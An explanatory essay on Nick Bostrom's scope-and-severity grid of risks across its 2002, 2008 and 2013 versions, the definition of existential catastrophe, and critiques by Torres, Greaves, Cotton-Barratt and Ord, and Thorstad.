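# Bostrom's grid of risks by scope and severity, and the definition of existential risk

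## What does the grid measure, and how did it change from 2002 to 2013?

Nick Bostrom uses the term "existential risk" for dangers that threaten the whole future of humanity, not only the people alive at the time. Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who directed the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which ran from 2005 to 2024. He drew a grid to compare existential risks with other risks. The vertical axis shows how many people a risk affects and the horizontal axis shows how badly it affects them, so the worst risks are at the top right.

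The grid has three versions, with six cells in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), twelve in the edited volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), and fifteen in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013). Several of the changes moved real cases from one cell to another. Ageing, which kills people in every generation without ending humanity, has never fit easily into the grid.

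### Scope, severity and probability

Scope, severity and probability together make up the size of a risk. Scope is the number of people it would affect (the 2008 definition also includes other beings that matter morally). Severity is how badly it would affect them, and probability is how likely the harm is. The labels differ across the three texts. Severity in this sense was called "intensity" in 2002 and 2008, and in 2008 "severity" meant the size of the risk as a whole.

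Bostrom's grid has two axes, scope and severity. He never drew a third axis for probability, so a risk's cell depends on how bad the outcome would be, regardless of how likely it is.

Expected value accounts for probability, which the grid leaves out. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an earthquake is certain to kill 10,000 people, and a new virus has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 10 million. The expected loss is 10,000 deaths in both cases, yet the two risks belong in different cells. This is why Bostrom says that, among equally probable risks, those closer to the top right are more serious. If the probabilities differ, position on the grid is not enough to determine which risk is worse.

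Probability here means reasonable belief on present evidence, not a physical fact about the world, so a risk can shrink when nothing changes except what people know. In Bostrom's example, an empty cave is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, and staying out is rational if the expected harm of going in exceeds the expected benefit. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but people at the time could not be sure of that, and Bostrom counts the test as the first man-made existential risk. Bostrom and Cirkovic likewise hold that an asteroid risk remains until astronomers have plotted every threatening orbit, even if no large asteroid is on course for Earth.

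The risk can also be much larger than the estimate in the best available study, because the study may be wrong. Bostrom takes this point from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg. To use made-up numbers, suppose a careful analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis contains a fatal mistake. If it does, suppose the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possible mistake then adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the risk. That is a thousand times the study's figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the chance that the study is wrong.

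In the 2002 paper, Bostrom also wrote that a risk is more serious if human action can make it much more or less probable. The later definitions leave this out. Being able to change a risk's probability is a good reason to work on it, but has little to do with how bad the risk is, so the grid is clearer without this criterion.

### Six cells in 2002

The first grid had three levels of scope (personal, local and global) and two of intensity (endurable and terminal). People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least cope with it. A terminal harm destroys its targets, or cripples them so thoroughly that they lose most of their chance of living the life they aspire to.

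At the personal level, the endurable example is a stolen car. The terminal example is a fatal car crash in the version on Bostrom's website and "death" in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* version, where Bostrom adds that permanent severe brain injury or a lifetime prison sentence would also count. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable, while genocide and the permanent enslavement of a people are terminal. At the global level, thinning of the ozone layer is endurable. The global terminal cell contains only an X, which marks existential risks.

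Bostrom classes a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, as an endurable global risk because humanity could eventually recover. The label can sound callous, but it refers to humanity as a whole. The same events are terminal for the people such a regime murders and for the ethnic groups it persecutes, so one disaster can occupy several cells of the grid, depending on the population considered. Similarly, Bostrom takes a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan to be terminal for the cities it hits but not existential for humankind. He also says explicitly that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable.

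The Reich example's place on the grid depends on the word "decade". If the same regime controlled the world permanently, it would move to the X. But neither axis of the 2002 grid measures time. Duration enters only indirectly, partly through the idea of recovery and partly through a parenthesis in the definition of "global", which covers the whole of humankind "(and our successors)". The two later versions are largely attempts to make duration explicit.

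### Twelve cells in 2008

In 2008, Bostrom and Cirkovic redefined "global" to mean a large part of the human population and moved future generations into a new row, "trans-generational". A trans-generational risk affects the present population and all the generations that could come to exist after it. They also added a column for imperceptible harms on the left, at the least severe end of the grid.

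The personal row now went from the loss of one hair, through a stolen car, to a fatal crash. The local row now included congestion from one extra vehicle as well as recession and genocide. The global row began with warming of 0.001 °C, had the Spanish flu pandemic in the middle and ended with "Ageing?". Human extinction was in the top right corner.

The book's main subject was global catastrophic risks, the editors' name for the four cells toward the top right of the grid, where the scope is global or trans-generational and the intensity is endurable or terminal. Existential risks are the worst part of that block. The editors admitted that the term "global catastrophic risk" lacks a sharp definition, and used it loosely for risks that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They justified covering such a mixed collection in one book by arguing that the risks share causes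 and effects. For example, a large asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and aerosols into the atmosphere and disturb the climate. The editors added that people with limited money and attention have to compare risks before they can choose among them.

They gave two reference points for the threshold and left the range between them vague. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars, such as a major earthquake, is too small. One that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, such as an influenza pandemic, is large enough, even if some region escapes unharmed.

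The editors used both the threshold and the grid, which sometimes classify the same event differently because one is based on death toll and the other on geographical spread. Their list of past global catastrophes includes the Nazi genocides and the Taiping Rebellion, a war in China from 1851 to 1864, whose death tolls easily pass the threshold. But genocide is the grid's own example of a *local* terminal risk, which places it outside the four cells. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* notes that global catastrophic risks still lack a single precise definition, and uses the 2008 wording instead.

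### Fifteen cells in 2013

The last version has five levels of scope and three of severity.

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | Loss of one Picasso painting | Loss of cultural heritage | X (existential risks) |
| Trans-generational | Loss of one species of beetle | A dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Warming of 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | A short-lived global tyranny |
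| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |

In 2013 Bostrom added a top row, "pan-generational", for harms that affect all or almost all future generations. He also narrowed "trans-generational", which in 2008 had covered every generation to come, to harms that affect humanity over numerous generations. Someone who applies the 2008 meaning to the 2013 grid will put existential risks one row too low. The change made room for long harms that eventually end, such as a thousand-year dark age, which fitted no row in 2008 because it would affect more than the present population but not all future generations.

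Bostrom renamed the right-hand column from "terminal" to "crushing" but kept almost the same definition: death, or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. In 2002 he classed a decade of Nazi-style rule over the world as endurable, because humanity would recover, whereas in 2013 he classed a short-lived global tyranny as crushing. The scope axis now shows how long a harm lasts, so the severity axis can show how bad it is for those who suffer it. A temporary tyranny still fits the definition imperfectly, because the harm is fatal or permanent only for the people who die under it or never recover.

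| | 2002 | 2008 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of scope | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Levels of severity | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Place of future generations | Inside "global" | Trans-generational (all of them) | Trans-generational (many) or pan-generational (all or almost all) |
| Cell of existential risks | Global, terminal | Trans-generational, terminal | Pan-generational, crushing |
| Place of ageing | No example given | Global, terminal, with a question mark | Trans-generational, crushing |

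Both later grids also have labels beyond their edges, "cosmic" above the top row and "hellish" to the right of the last column. A risk of cosmic scope would destroy humanity's future and also leave our entire future light cone, the part of the universe that anything starting from here could ever reach, unable to produce intelligent or self-aware beings. Bostrom gives no example, but the 2002 paper describes an event that seems to qualify, a vacuum collapse that would spread at the speed of light and tear all matter apart.

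Hellish severity means conditions worse than death or non-existence. Bostrom and Cirkovic mention permanent and extreme forms of slavery or mind control, and Bostrom later mentions horrible incurable diseases. Whether such conditions exist depends on one's theory of value. The 2013 paper does not explore either extension, but its definition of existential risk allows for both because it requires *at least* pan-generational scope and *at least* crushing severity.

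### Where does ageing belong?

In 2002 Bostrom defined intensity by what happens to each individual in the group. Ageing eventually kills nearly everyone who does not die of something else first, and it will do the same to their successors. Taken literally, the 2002 definitions make ageing a global, terminal risk, which belongs in the grid cell marked X, for existential risks. Bostrom did not intend this. In a note to the paper, he counts the world's 150,000 deaths a day as part of a potentially existential disaster only on the view that a good future for our technologically enhanced descendants has to include a large share of the people alive now.

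The 2008 grid separated ageing from extinction by placing ageing one row lower. In *A New Typology of Risks*, the philosopher Phil Torres (2015) suspects that Bostrom added the trans-generational row because of the puzzle of ageing. If so, the new row only partly solved it. The question mark beside ageing was deserved, because the global row is for harms to people now living, and ageing will also kill their grandchildren.

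The move to the trans-generational row in 2013 makes better sense, because ageing has crushed a great many generations but presumably someone may one day find a cure. If nobody ever does, ageing will have killed people in every generation, and by the grid's definitions it will move up into the cell of existential risks. Bostrom might accept this, since he says elsewhere in the paper that permanently losing any chance to transform human biology may itself be an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks that a long succession of mortal generations could be a splendid future will find the result absurd. The problem arises because the grid uses one severity axis for harm to individuals and harm to populations, although something can kill every member of a population while the population itself continues to thrive.

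### Torres's objections to the axes

Torres's main complaint in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015) is that the 2008 scope axis mixes space with time. Personal, local and global risks differ in how many people they affect at a given moment, while trans-generational risks are distinguished by how long their effects last. Torres gives the example of a survivable mutation that a person can pass on to children. It may affect only one person at a time but continue through the family indefinitely, and the 2008 grid has no cell for a personal, endurable harm that crosses generations. Torres also classifies both the bombing of Hiroshima and Superstorm Sandy, which struck New York in 2012, as local and endurable, though the effects of the bombing lasted for generations and those of the storm did not.

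The remedy is to split scope into two axes, one for space and one for time, which makes three axes with intensity. The inherited mutation and a survivable case of skin cancer are then both personal and endurable, but the mutation is trans-generational and the cancer is generational.

Some of this also applies to the 2013 version, since pan-generational scope adds another stretch of time to the same mixed axis. One defence is that Bostrom defines scope as the size of the population at risk, which can be read as a single headcount over all of time. The 2013 definition of "local" also covers any "distinct group", and a person's descendants are a distinct group. On that reading, the inherited mutation is a local, endurable risk and does have a cell in the grid, but the grid still can't distinguish Hiroshima from Sandy. That loss is tolerable in a diagram meant to pick out the top right corner,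 but Torres's version is better as a general classification of risks.

However, it does not solve the problem of ageing. Torres classes ageing as global, terminal and *generational*, because each individual dies while the lineage goes on. But every generation inherits ageing, so it should be trans-generational by the test that Torres applies to the mutation. Without saying so, Torres has also used the time axis to separate harm to individuals from harm to the population. That is a different distinction from how many generations a harm affects, and the two classify ageing differently.

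Another criticism is that the 2008 grid counts permanence twice. A trans-generational harm already lasts for all time, and a "terminal" harm must also involve a permanent loss of quality of life. Torres calls the definition of existential risk tautological, though "redundant" would be fairer. The 2013 definitions repeat permanence too, but this matters little because the columns have to work in every row. The repetition is superfluous only at the top of the grid. In the personal row, permanence distinguishes a life sentence from a week in jail.

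Torres also objects to the "imperceptible" column. People can endure a harm they barely notice, so Torres says that listing "imperceptible" beside "endurable" is "like calling a kitchen a 'small house.'" The 2013 grid keeps the column, so the objection still applies. It is fair as a point about ordinary English, but the categories as defined do not overlap, because an endurable risk has to cause significant harm. Dropping the column also creates a problem. Torres's scheme counts every event of global scope as a global catastrophic risk and has no category for trivial harms, so it would seem to include a warming of 0.001 °C.

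The 2013 version most clearly avoids the objection to the word "terminal". In 2008 that label covered outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life, so it overlapped with "endurable" in the everyday sense. Torres makes a similar point about the label "human extinction" in the top right cell, which names only some of the outcomes that belong there. The 2013 version labels the column "crushing" and again marks the cell with an X.

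Torres would have preferred to keep "terminal" but restrict it to its dictionary meaning, so that a population is either dead or alive. This is tidier, but it splits the category Bostrom built the grid to show, because a totalitarian regime with permanent control of the world becomes an "endurable" risk, separate from extinction. Torres agrees that the worst such regimes should still count as existential risks, since they could rule out lives worth living as effectively as annihilation would. The new axes do not show which regimes are bad enough, so that judgment still depends on Bostrom's definition, which refers to a drastic loss of potential.

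## What counts as an existential catastrophe?

The top right cell of the grid contains only an X, so readers need a definition in words to tell which disasters belong there. Bostrom has published three wordings of that definition, each with one part covering extinction and another covering futures in which humanity survives but loses most of what it could have had. Such a disaster is an existential catastrophe, and an existential risk is a risk that one will happen.

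| | 2002 | 2008 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" | "extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" | "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" |
| Survival with a great loss | "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" | A permanent and drastic fall in its quality of life, "compared to what would otherwise have been possible" | "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development" |

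### What the words do

Without the word "premature" in the definition, every extinction would be an existential catastrophe, however late it came. Bostrom did not intend this even in 2002, when he wrote that using up the last resources of the reachable universe after an astronomically long time may be the best ending we can hope for, and that calling it an existential risk would be misleading. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves agrees, pointing out that humanity's eventual extinction is physically inevitable, so only an early extinction can matter to anyone's decisions.

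"Earth-originating intelligent life" includes descendants who are not *Homo sapiens*. Torres imagines that over millions of years humans evolve into a wiser and kinder species. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, but nothing terrible would have happened. Greaves adds that location does not matter. If people left a ruined Earth and lived equally well on other planets, humanity would have survived. A thriving alien civilization, however, would not make up for the loss of ours.

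The phrase does not specify how much intelligence is enough. In another of Torres's cases, a volcanic winter kills all humans but spares the chimpanzees, which are surely intelligent in some sense. The natural reply is that a planet of chimpanzees has lost most of its potential, so the second part of the definition applies even if the first does not. Greaves would also add "sentient" to the phrase, because intelligence without the capacity for experience leaves out half of what she thinks makes humans special.

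The most important word in the 2013 definition is "desirable". Torres describes someone copying a religious extremist's mind into a computer. The copy multiplies, and its successors become superintelligent, exterminate humanity and colonize the cosmos. Quoting Bostrom's 2002 wording, Torres argues that the definition cannot count this as an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life from Earth survives and becomes highly developed. Under the 2013 wording, the answer depends on whether a cosmos full of murderous fanatics is a desirable development.

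Bostrom acknowledged in 2002 that this has a drawback, since people who do not know what is desirable cannot identify all the catastrophes. He also conceded that if it really were better not to exist, humanity's collective suicide would not be an existential disaster.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves regards this as essentially equivalent to Bostrom's definition. Ord doesn't mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left, and he uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like Bostrom's longer phrase. He also omits "permanent" from the definition, though his discussion makes clear that he means permanent destruction.

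### Four ways to lose the future

In 2013 Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes based on their relation to technological maturity, the point at which a civilization has come close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature it could feasibly achieve.

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Example | Nearest class in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone | Bang |
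| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Civilization collapses and cannot rebuild, because the easily mined coal, oil and minerals are gone | Crunch |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is hopelessly flawed from the start | Machines without consciousness replace people, so nobody is left to enjoy the wealth | Shriek |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then loses them | Hostile aliens with better technology destroy a flourishing civilization | Whimper |

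The 2013 classes match the older names only loosely. A bang had to be fairly sudden, so a slow decline to extinction had no obvious place in the 2002 scheme, but it fits easily into the first 2013 class. The 2002 scheme also used "posthumanity", a stage at which technology has radically enhanced our descendants, as its dividing line. Technological maturity is a better line because it does not assume that anyone wants to become posthuman.

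Whimpers also fall into more than one class in the 2013 scheme. One of Bostrom's 2002 examples is evolutionary competition that gradually eliminates everything we value. He suspected that near-term choices could make this outcome inevitable long before anyone noticed the damage. The 2013 scheme classes the decay as a flawed realization if it is already inevitable when humanity reaches maturity, and as subsequent ruination only if the prospects were good at that point.

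### Can a comfortable world be a catastrophe?

Suppose humanity ends poverty and disease but then permanently stops developing, far short of technological maturity. This is an existential catastrophe under the 2013 definition, which includes permanent stagnation. But the grid's top right cell, where existential risks belong, is for "crushing" harms, and the people in this world live better than we do.

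Bostrom's own example of a crunch, Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, is even harder to fit into the grid. In the novel, a world government keeps its citizens content and society static. The 2002 test of a terminal harm was whether people lose the life they aspire to, and most of Huxley's citizens have not lost it, because the state has trained them to want the life they have.

The 2008 wording partly closes this gap because it compares people's quality of life with what would otherwise have been possible, and a comfortable civilization may fall far short of that. But Bostrom and Cirkovic include this comparison only in their definition of existential risk, not in their definition of "terminal", the label on the column. Adding it there would cause a problem lower down the grid, where someone who narrowly missed the chance of a far richer life would be in the same cell as the victim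 of a fatal car crash.

Measuring only quality of life also leaves out the number of lives. Greaves's examples of existential catastrophe include extreme climate change that permanently reduces how many people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer. The smaller population might live as well as the larger one would have. But if a future with far fewer good lives is much worse, humanity would still have lost most of its potential.

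The grid and the definition can also conflict over how long a harm must last. Torres objects that a civilization crippled for a billion years has not suffered a *permanent* loss if it finally recovers. The definition therefore excludes this case, but the 2013 grid may include it, because a harm needs to affect only "almost all" future generations to count as pan-generational. Ageing, if nobody ever cures it, also fits the grid better than the definition.

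The simplest fix is to read severity in the top row as damage to humanity's prospects rather than to individual lives. Stagnation then belongs in the top right cell, but incurable ageing does not have to. The drawback is that "crushing" means something different for humanity than for a person in a car crash, so the grid can illustrate the definition but cannot replace it.

### A dictatorship with a way out

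The definition has its own problem with losses that are nearly total. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, start from a case that Bostrom's definition handles well. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, makes rebellion impossible and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counted, the eruption would be the existential catastrophe. Under Bostrom's definition, it is the takeover, which did most of the damage.

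They then change one detail, giving humanity a slight chance of escaping the regime. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out the kind of event that people worried about existential risk want to prevent. If it is one and humanity later escapes, the supposedly permanent loss was not permanent.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential is a matter of degree. They propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value, where "value" is whatever we care about and the probabilities are objective. Under this definition, the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe as soon as it occurs, whatever happens later.

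Cotton-Barratt and Ord also define the opposite kind of event, one after which expected value is much higher than before. They call this an existential eucatastrophe, using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one "existential hope". Escape from the dictatorship would qualify, and the origin of life on Earth probably did, if it was unlikely beforehand.

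Hope and risk are often two descriptions of the same thing. Greaves considers a good outcome that is neither very likely nor very unlikely. Expected value rises a lot if it happens and falls a lot if it doesn't, so the same work increases hope and reduces risk. The two differ when the good outcome is already almost certain, because its arrival would then add little to expected value, while its failure would still be a catastrophe.

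### Value lost in fact and value lost in expectation

Greaves also considers defining an existential catastrophe without probabilities, as an event that actually destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. But under this definition, nobody living under a new world dictatorship could be sure whether its arrival was an existential catastrophe, because it wouldn't count as one if the regime fell after ten years.

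Trivial acts could also count as existential catastrophes. Helping someone across the road may change which people are born later, and one of them may found a permanent tyranny. Greaves finds it a little strange to call such an act an existential catastrophe, but does not think this refutes the definition. Nobody could have foreseen the result, and refusing to help was just as likely to end in disaster, so calling the act a catastrophe gives no reason not to help. Still, she prefers a definition in terms of expected value.

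She also asks what "potential" could mean if not expected value. It could mean the value of the best future still possible, but then hardly anything would ever reduce humanity's potential, because almost nothing becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom back in place. Greaves's more realistic example is a dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The takeover is plainly a catastrophe, even though the best possible future is as good as it was before.

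"Potential" could also mean the value to expect if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves objects that potential in this sense could survive a permanent dictatorship intact, since the dictators are part of humanity and the best course would presumably include giving up power. People fear such a dictatorship precisely because they do not expect humanity to act well. She concludes that "potential", properly understood, is just expected value, and that the term "expected value" is clearer.

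### Greaves's test

Greaves measures the loss against extinction. An event is an existential catastrophe if the expected value lost through it is more than a large fraction of what humanity would lose by going extinct immediately and painlessly. In simplified symbols:

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

Here E is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) is its expected value if the event C happens, and E(X) is its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once. The fraction α is less than 1. Greaves suggests that it could be 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague.

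Suppose, using invented numbers, that the future is worth 60 in expectation and extinction is worth 0. Then a dictatorship takes over. It has a 99% chance of lasting, which would make the future worth 2, and a 1% chance of giving way to a future worth 60. The new expected value is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 60 = 2.58. The loss is 57.42, or about 96% of the loss from extinction, so the takeover passes the test even with α at 90%, although the best possible future is still achievable and still worth 60.

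The choice of α matters when escape is more likely. With a 20% chance of escape, the expected value is 13.6 and the loss is about 77%, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%. With a 50% chance of escape, the loss is about 48%, so the takeover doesn't count under either value of α.

In their own example, Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that if the last hope of escape later disappears, this is a second existential catastrophe, because it destroys most of the expected value that was left. With the same numbers, however, expected value would fall only from 2.58 to 2, a loss of about 22%. Their claim holds only if life under the regime is worth almost nothing. If it is worth exactly 0, the 1% chance of escape is worth 0.6, and losing it destroys all the remaining expected value. A second catastrophe of this kind can therefore be tiny compared with the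 first, because each loss is measured as a fraction of the expected value left just before it.

The formula also works only if extinction would be a loss. If the future is expected to be worse than extinction, the right-hand side is negative, and even an event that changes nothing counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves acknowledges that some people do not think premature extinction would be very bad, and says they would need a different benchmark.

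### Why bad news is not a catastrophe

E(C) can mean two things, and Greaves uses a case she calls "Secret lock-in" to separate them. A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement hopes to overthrow it. Only the inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime permanent. The public may one day find out, but intuitively the catastrophe happened at the takeover, not at the discovery.

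Suppose that before the discovery people reasonably think there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent. If a permanent regime is worth 2 and a temporary one 60, the expected value is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 60 = 54.2. Convincing evidence of permanence lowers their estimate to about 2. If E(C) means the value people should expect after learning that C has happened (conditioning on C), the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe.

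Greaves prefers an operation called counterfactual imaging, which considers only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. Finding evidence that a regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so imaging leaves the probability of permanence at 10% and the expected value at 54.2. The discovery therefore does not count as a catastrophe. She admits that this matters little in practice. Even if the discovery did count as a catastrophe, spending money to prevent it would not be justified, because nobody could make bad news less likely without also losing the chance of good news.

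Greaves uses evidential probabilities, meaning those that a person's evidence supports. This creates a puzzle about the past. If a permanent tyranny began in 2010 and everyone knew about it, their evidence in 2023 would already include it, so adding it would change nothing. The test would seem to imply that the tyranny was not a catastrophe. Greaves answers that it was a catastrophe relative to the evidence available before it happened.

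Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective chances, which avoid the puzzle because the chance of a good future dropped when the tyranny began, whether or not anyone knew. But using objective chances requires specifying which ones count. If the basic laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1 and no event ever changes expected value. The relevant chances would then have to come from a higher level of description, as when President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves thinks either approach is defensible but finds evidential probabilities simpler.

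Combining these choices, she prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She keeps "permanent" to exclude an enormous but brief burst of suffering.

### How recent reviews use the term

Most recent reviews use simpler definitions. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a report for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, quotes both Bostrom and Ord and notes that the field has not settled on a definition. Its own definition of existential risk is the potential for hazards to cause human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. This suits an agency that deals with disasters, but it seems to leave out *Brave New World* and any stable dictatorship, since a society that never changes has not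 collapsed.

Two months later, a survey of the research literature that Sundaram also co-wrote gave a broader definition. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) describes existential risk as the risk of extinction or of catastrophes that people judge to be of similar magnitude. Its examples are a permanent global collapse and a "long-lasting" global dictatorship, so it does not require permanence in every case. This definition is close to Greaves's because it compares other catastrophes with extinction, but it does not use probabilities as hers does.

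Recent sources also use Ord's language of potential. *Solving the Right Problem* (Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute) reviews how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and gives human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential as examples. Globaia's online map of existential risks, last updated in November 2026, covers threats that could cause extinction or permanently close off humanity's potential for flourishing. A comfortable civilization that never develops further could count under either description, depending on how much more it could have achieved.

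## Why does the grid rank existential risks first, and whose values does that assume?

Under Bostrom's rule, equally probable risks grow more serious towards the upper right of the grid. The rule can rank two risks only when one is at least as high on the grid and at least as far to the right as the other. It does not settle whether genocide (local, crushing) is worse than the loss of cultural heritage (pan-generational, endurable). But existential risks are in the top row and the right-hand column, so they rank above every other equally probable risk on the grid.

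How far existential risks outrank other risks depends on moral assumptions. In 2013, Bostrom assumed that lives usually have significant positive value and that values add up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumed that the value of a life of a given length and quality does not depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. He called these assumptions simplifications and said they could be relaxed.

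### From Parfit's wars to 100 million lives

Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater. Civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for another billion, so the survivors' descendants could have nearly all of human history ahead of them.

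Bostrom calculates that if a billion people live on Earth at any given time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. He considers this estimate cautious because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Reducing the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then save 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8, or 100 million, lives in expectation.

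Bostrom derives from this a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", one without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impartial concern for others, and accepts that there are other moral ends. It differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can eliminate existential risk, so the worst case of every action includes humanity's end. Maximin would therefore favour whatever is best if extinction is imminent, which Bostrom says would mean partying as if there were no tomorrow.

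### Do future people count?

Parfit's answer depends almost entirely on people who do not exist yet. With a population of 8 billion, the war with survivors kills 7.92 billion people, and the war without survivors kills 80 million more. Someone who counts only existing people will therefore side with the majority and judge extinction only slightly worse than a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone.

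A milder view, on which merely possible people count for less, does not change the calculation much. If each future life counts for a thousandth of a present one, 10^16 future lives still count as much as 10 trillion present ones. The weight would have to fall below about one in a million before those future lives counted for less than the 8 billion people alive today.

The philosopher James Lenman disputes that a longer human history is better in itself. Humanity will end at some point, and he argues that from an impersonal standpoint it hardly matters when, at least if the end does not come too soon. The fact that the end is inevitable is not enough to show that its timing hardly matters, since every person's death is inevitable too and dying young is still a misfortune. But a person who dies young has lost something, and it is less clear who loses if humanity ends early. Lenman can still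 say that extinction would be terrible for the generation that lives through it.

Bostrom argues that even people who reject his arithmetic have reasons to prioritize existential risks. The philosopher Robert Adams bases concern for the future on a commitment to humanity as a vast shared project, which includes the search for knowledge, the arts and a more just society. Bostrom adds that we may owe it to our ancestors to pass on what they left us. These are good reasons to put extinction near the top of a list of disasters. But they do not show that cutting its probability by one in 100 million is worth 100 million lives, because neither the importance of a shared project nor a debt to ancestors obviously grows in proportion to the number of descendants.

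### How long would the future last?

The figure of 10^16 lives assumes that humanity survives for ten million centuries. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad accepts adding up lives for the sake of argument but disputes the numbers. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep its extinction risk below about two in a million in each century. Many longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, put the risk for this century at 15 to 20%. From that level, Bostrom's "small" reduction in total risk means dividing the risk in every century by about 100,000.

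People today have little control over the dangers of the distant future, so in *High risk, low reward* Thorstad asks what they gain by making only their own century safer. If the risk in every century is r, humanity can expect to survive for another (1 − r)/r centuries, which is four centuries when r is 20%. Thorstad shows that subtracting f from this century's risk adds f/r centuries to that expected survival. The table applies this formula to Bostrom's population of a billion and his risk reduction of one in 100 million.

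| Constant risk per century | Expected future lives | Expected lives gained by the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 billion | 50 |
| 1% | About 100 billion | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | About 1 trillion | 10,000 |

Reducing one century's risk by a fixed amount does less good in a more dangerous world, because a later catastrophe will probably end humanity soon afterwards. Reducing it by a given proportion is worth the same at every level of risk. Going from 20% to 10% does no more good than going from 2% to 1%, because the larger cut protects a shorter expected future. If later centuries are more valuable, reducing risk is worth more, but mostly when risk is low. For example, if the value of each century grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 495 times the present century when risk is 2% per century, but only 4.5 times when it is 20%.

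This changes if the danger is temporary. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, risk is high while a civilization learns to manage powerful technology and then falls to a permanently low level. Suppose that the risk is 20% this century and one in a million per century from then on. A civilization that survives this century can expect to last about a million more, with 10^15 lives, and Bostrom's reduction is worth 10 million lives again. That estimate depends on the hypothesis, because anyone who believes the risk is 20% now needs a reason to think it will soon become tiny. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis lacks good support.

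Thorstad's other objection is that the future population may be small. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even if no catastrophe occurs. Demographers doubt that high-fertility groups or new technology will reverse the decline. This is the weaker objection because the projection extends one fertility rate over many centuries in which almost everything else may change.

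The problem remains even if people settle space. Thorstad adapts a model by Christian Tarsney that compares spending a million dollars on survival with spending it on global health. If people spread through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light, survival is the better investment when the risk per century is below about 1.34%. If each new colony needs a thousand years to fill up before it sends out settlers, that threshold falls to about 0.145%.

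This narrows the gap between the marked cell and the cells near it, but doesn't reverse the grid's order. Extinction would still kill everyone alive, and Thorstad's models leave out catastrophes that humanity survives. Thorstad suggests that if few people remain to be born, a war or famine that permanently lowers the population could prevent a tenth or a hundredth as many future lives as extinction would. Discounting future people also makes a large difference when the total is 4 billion lives, though it made little difference when the total was 10^16.

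### Is the marked cell the worst one?

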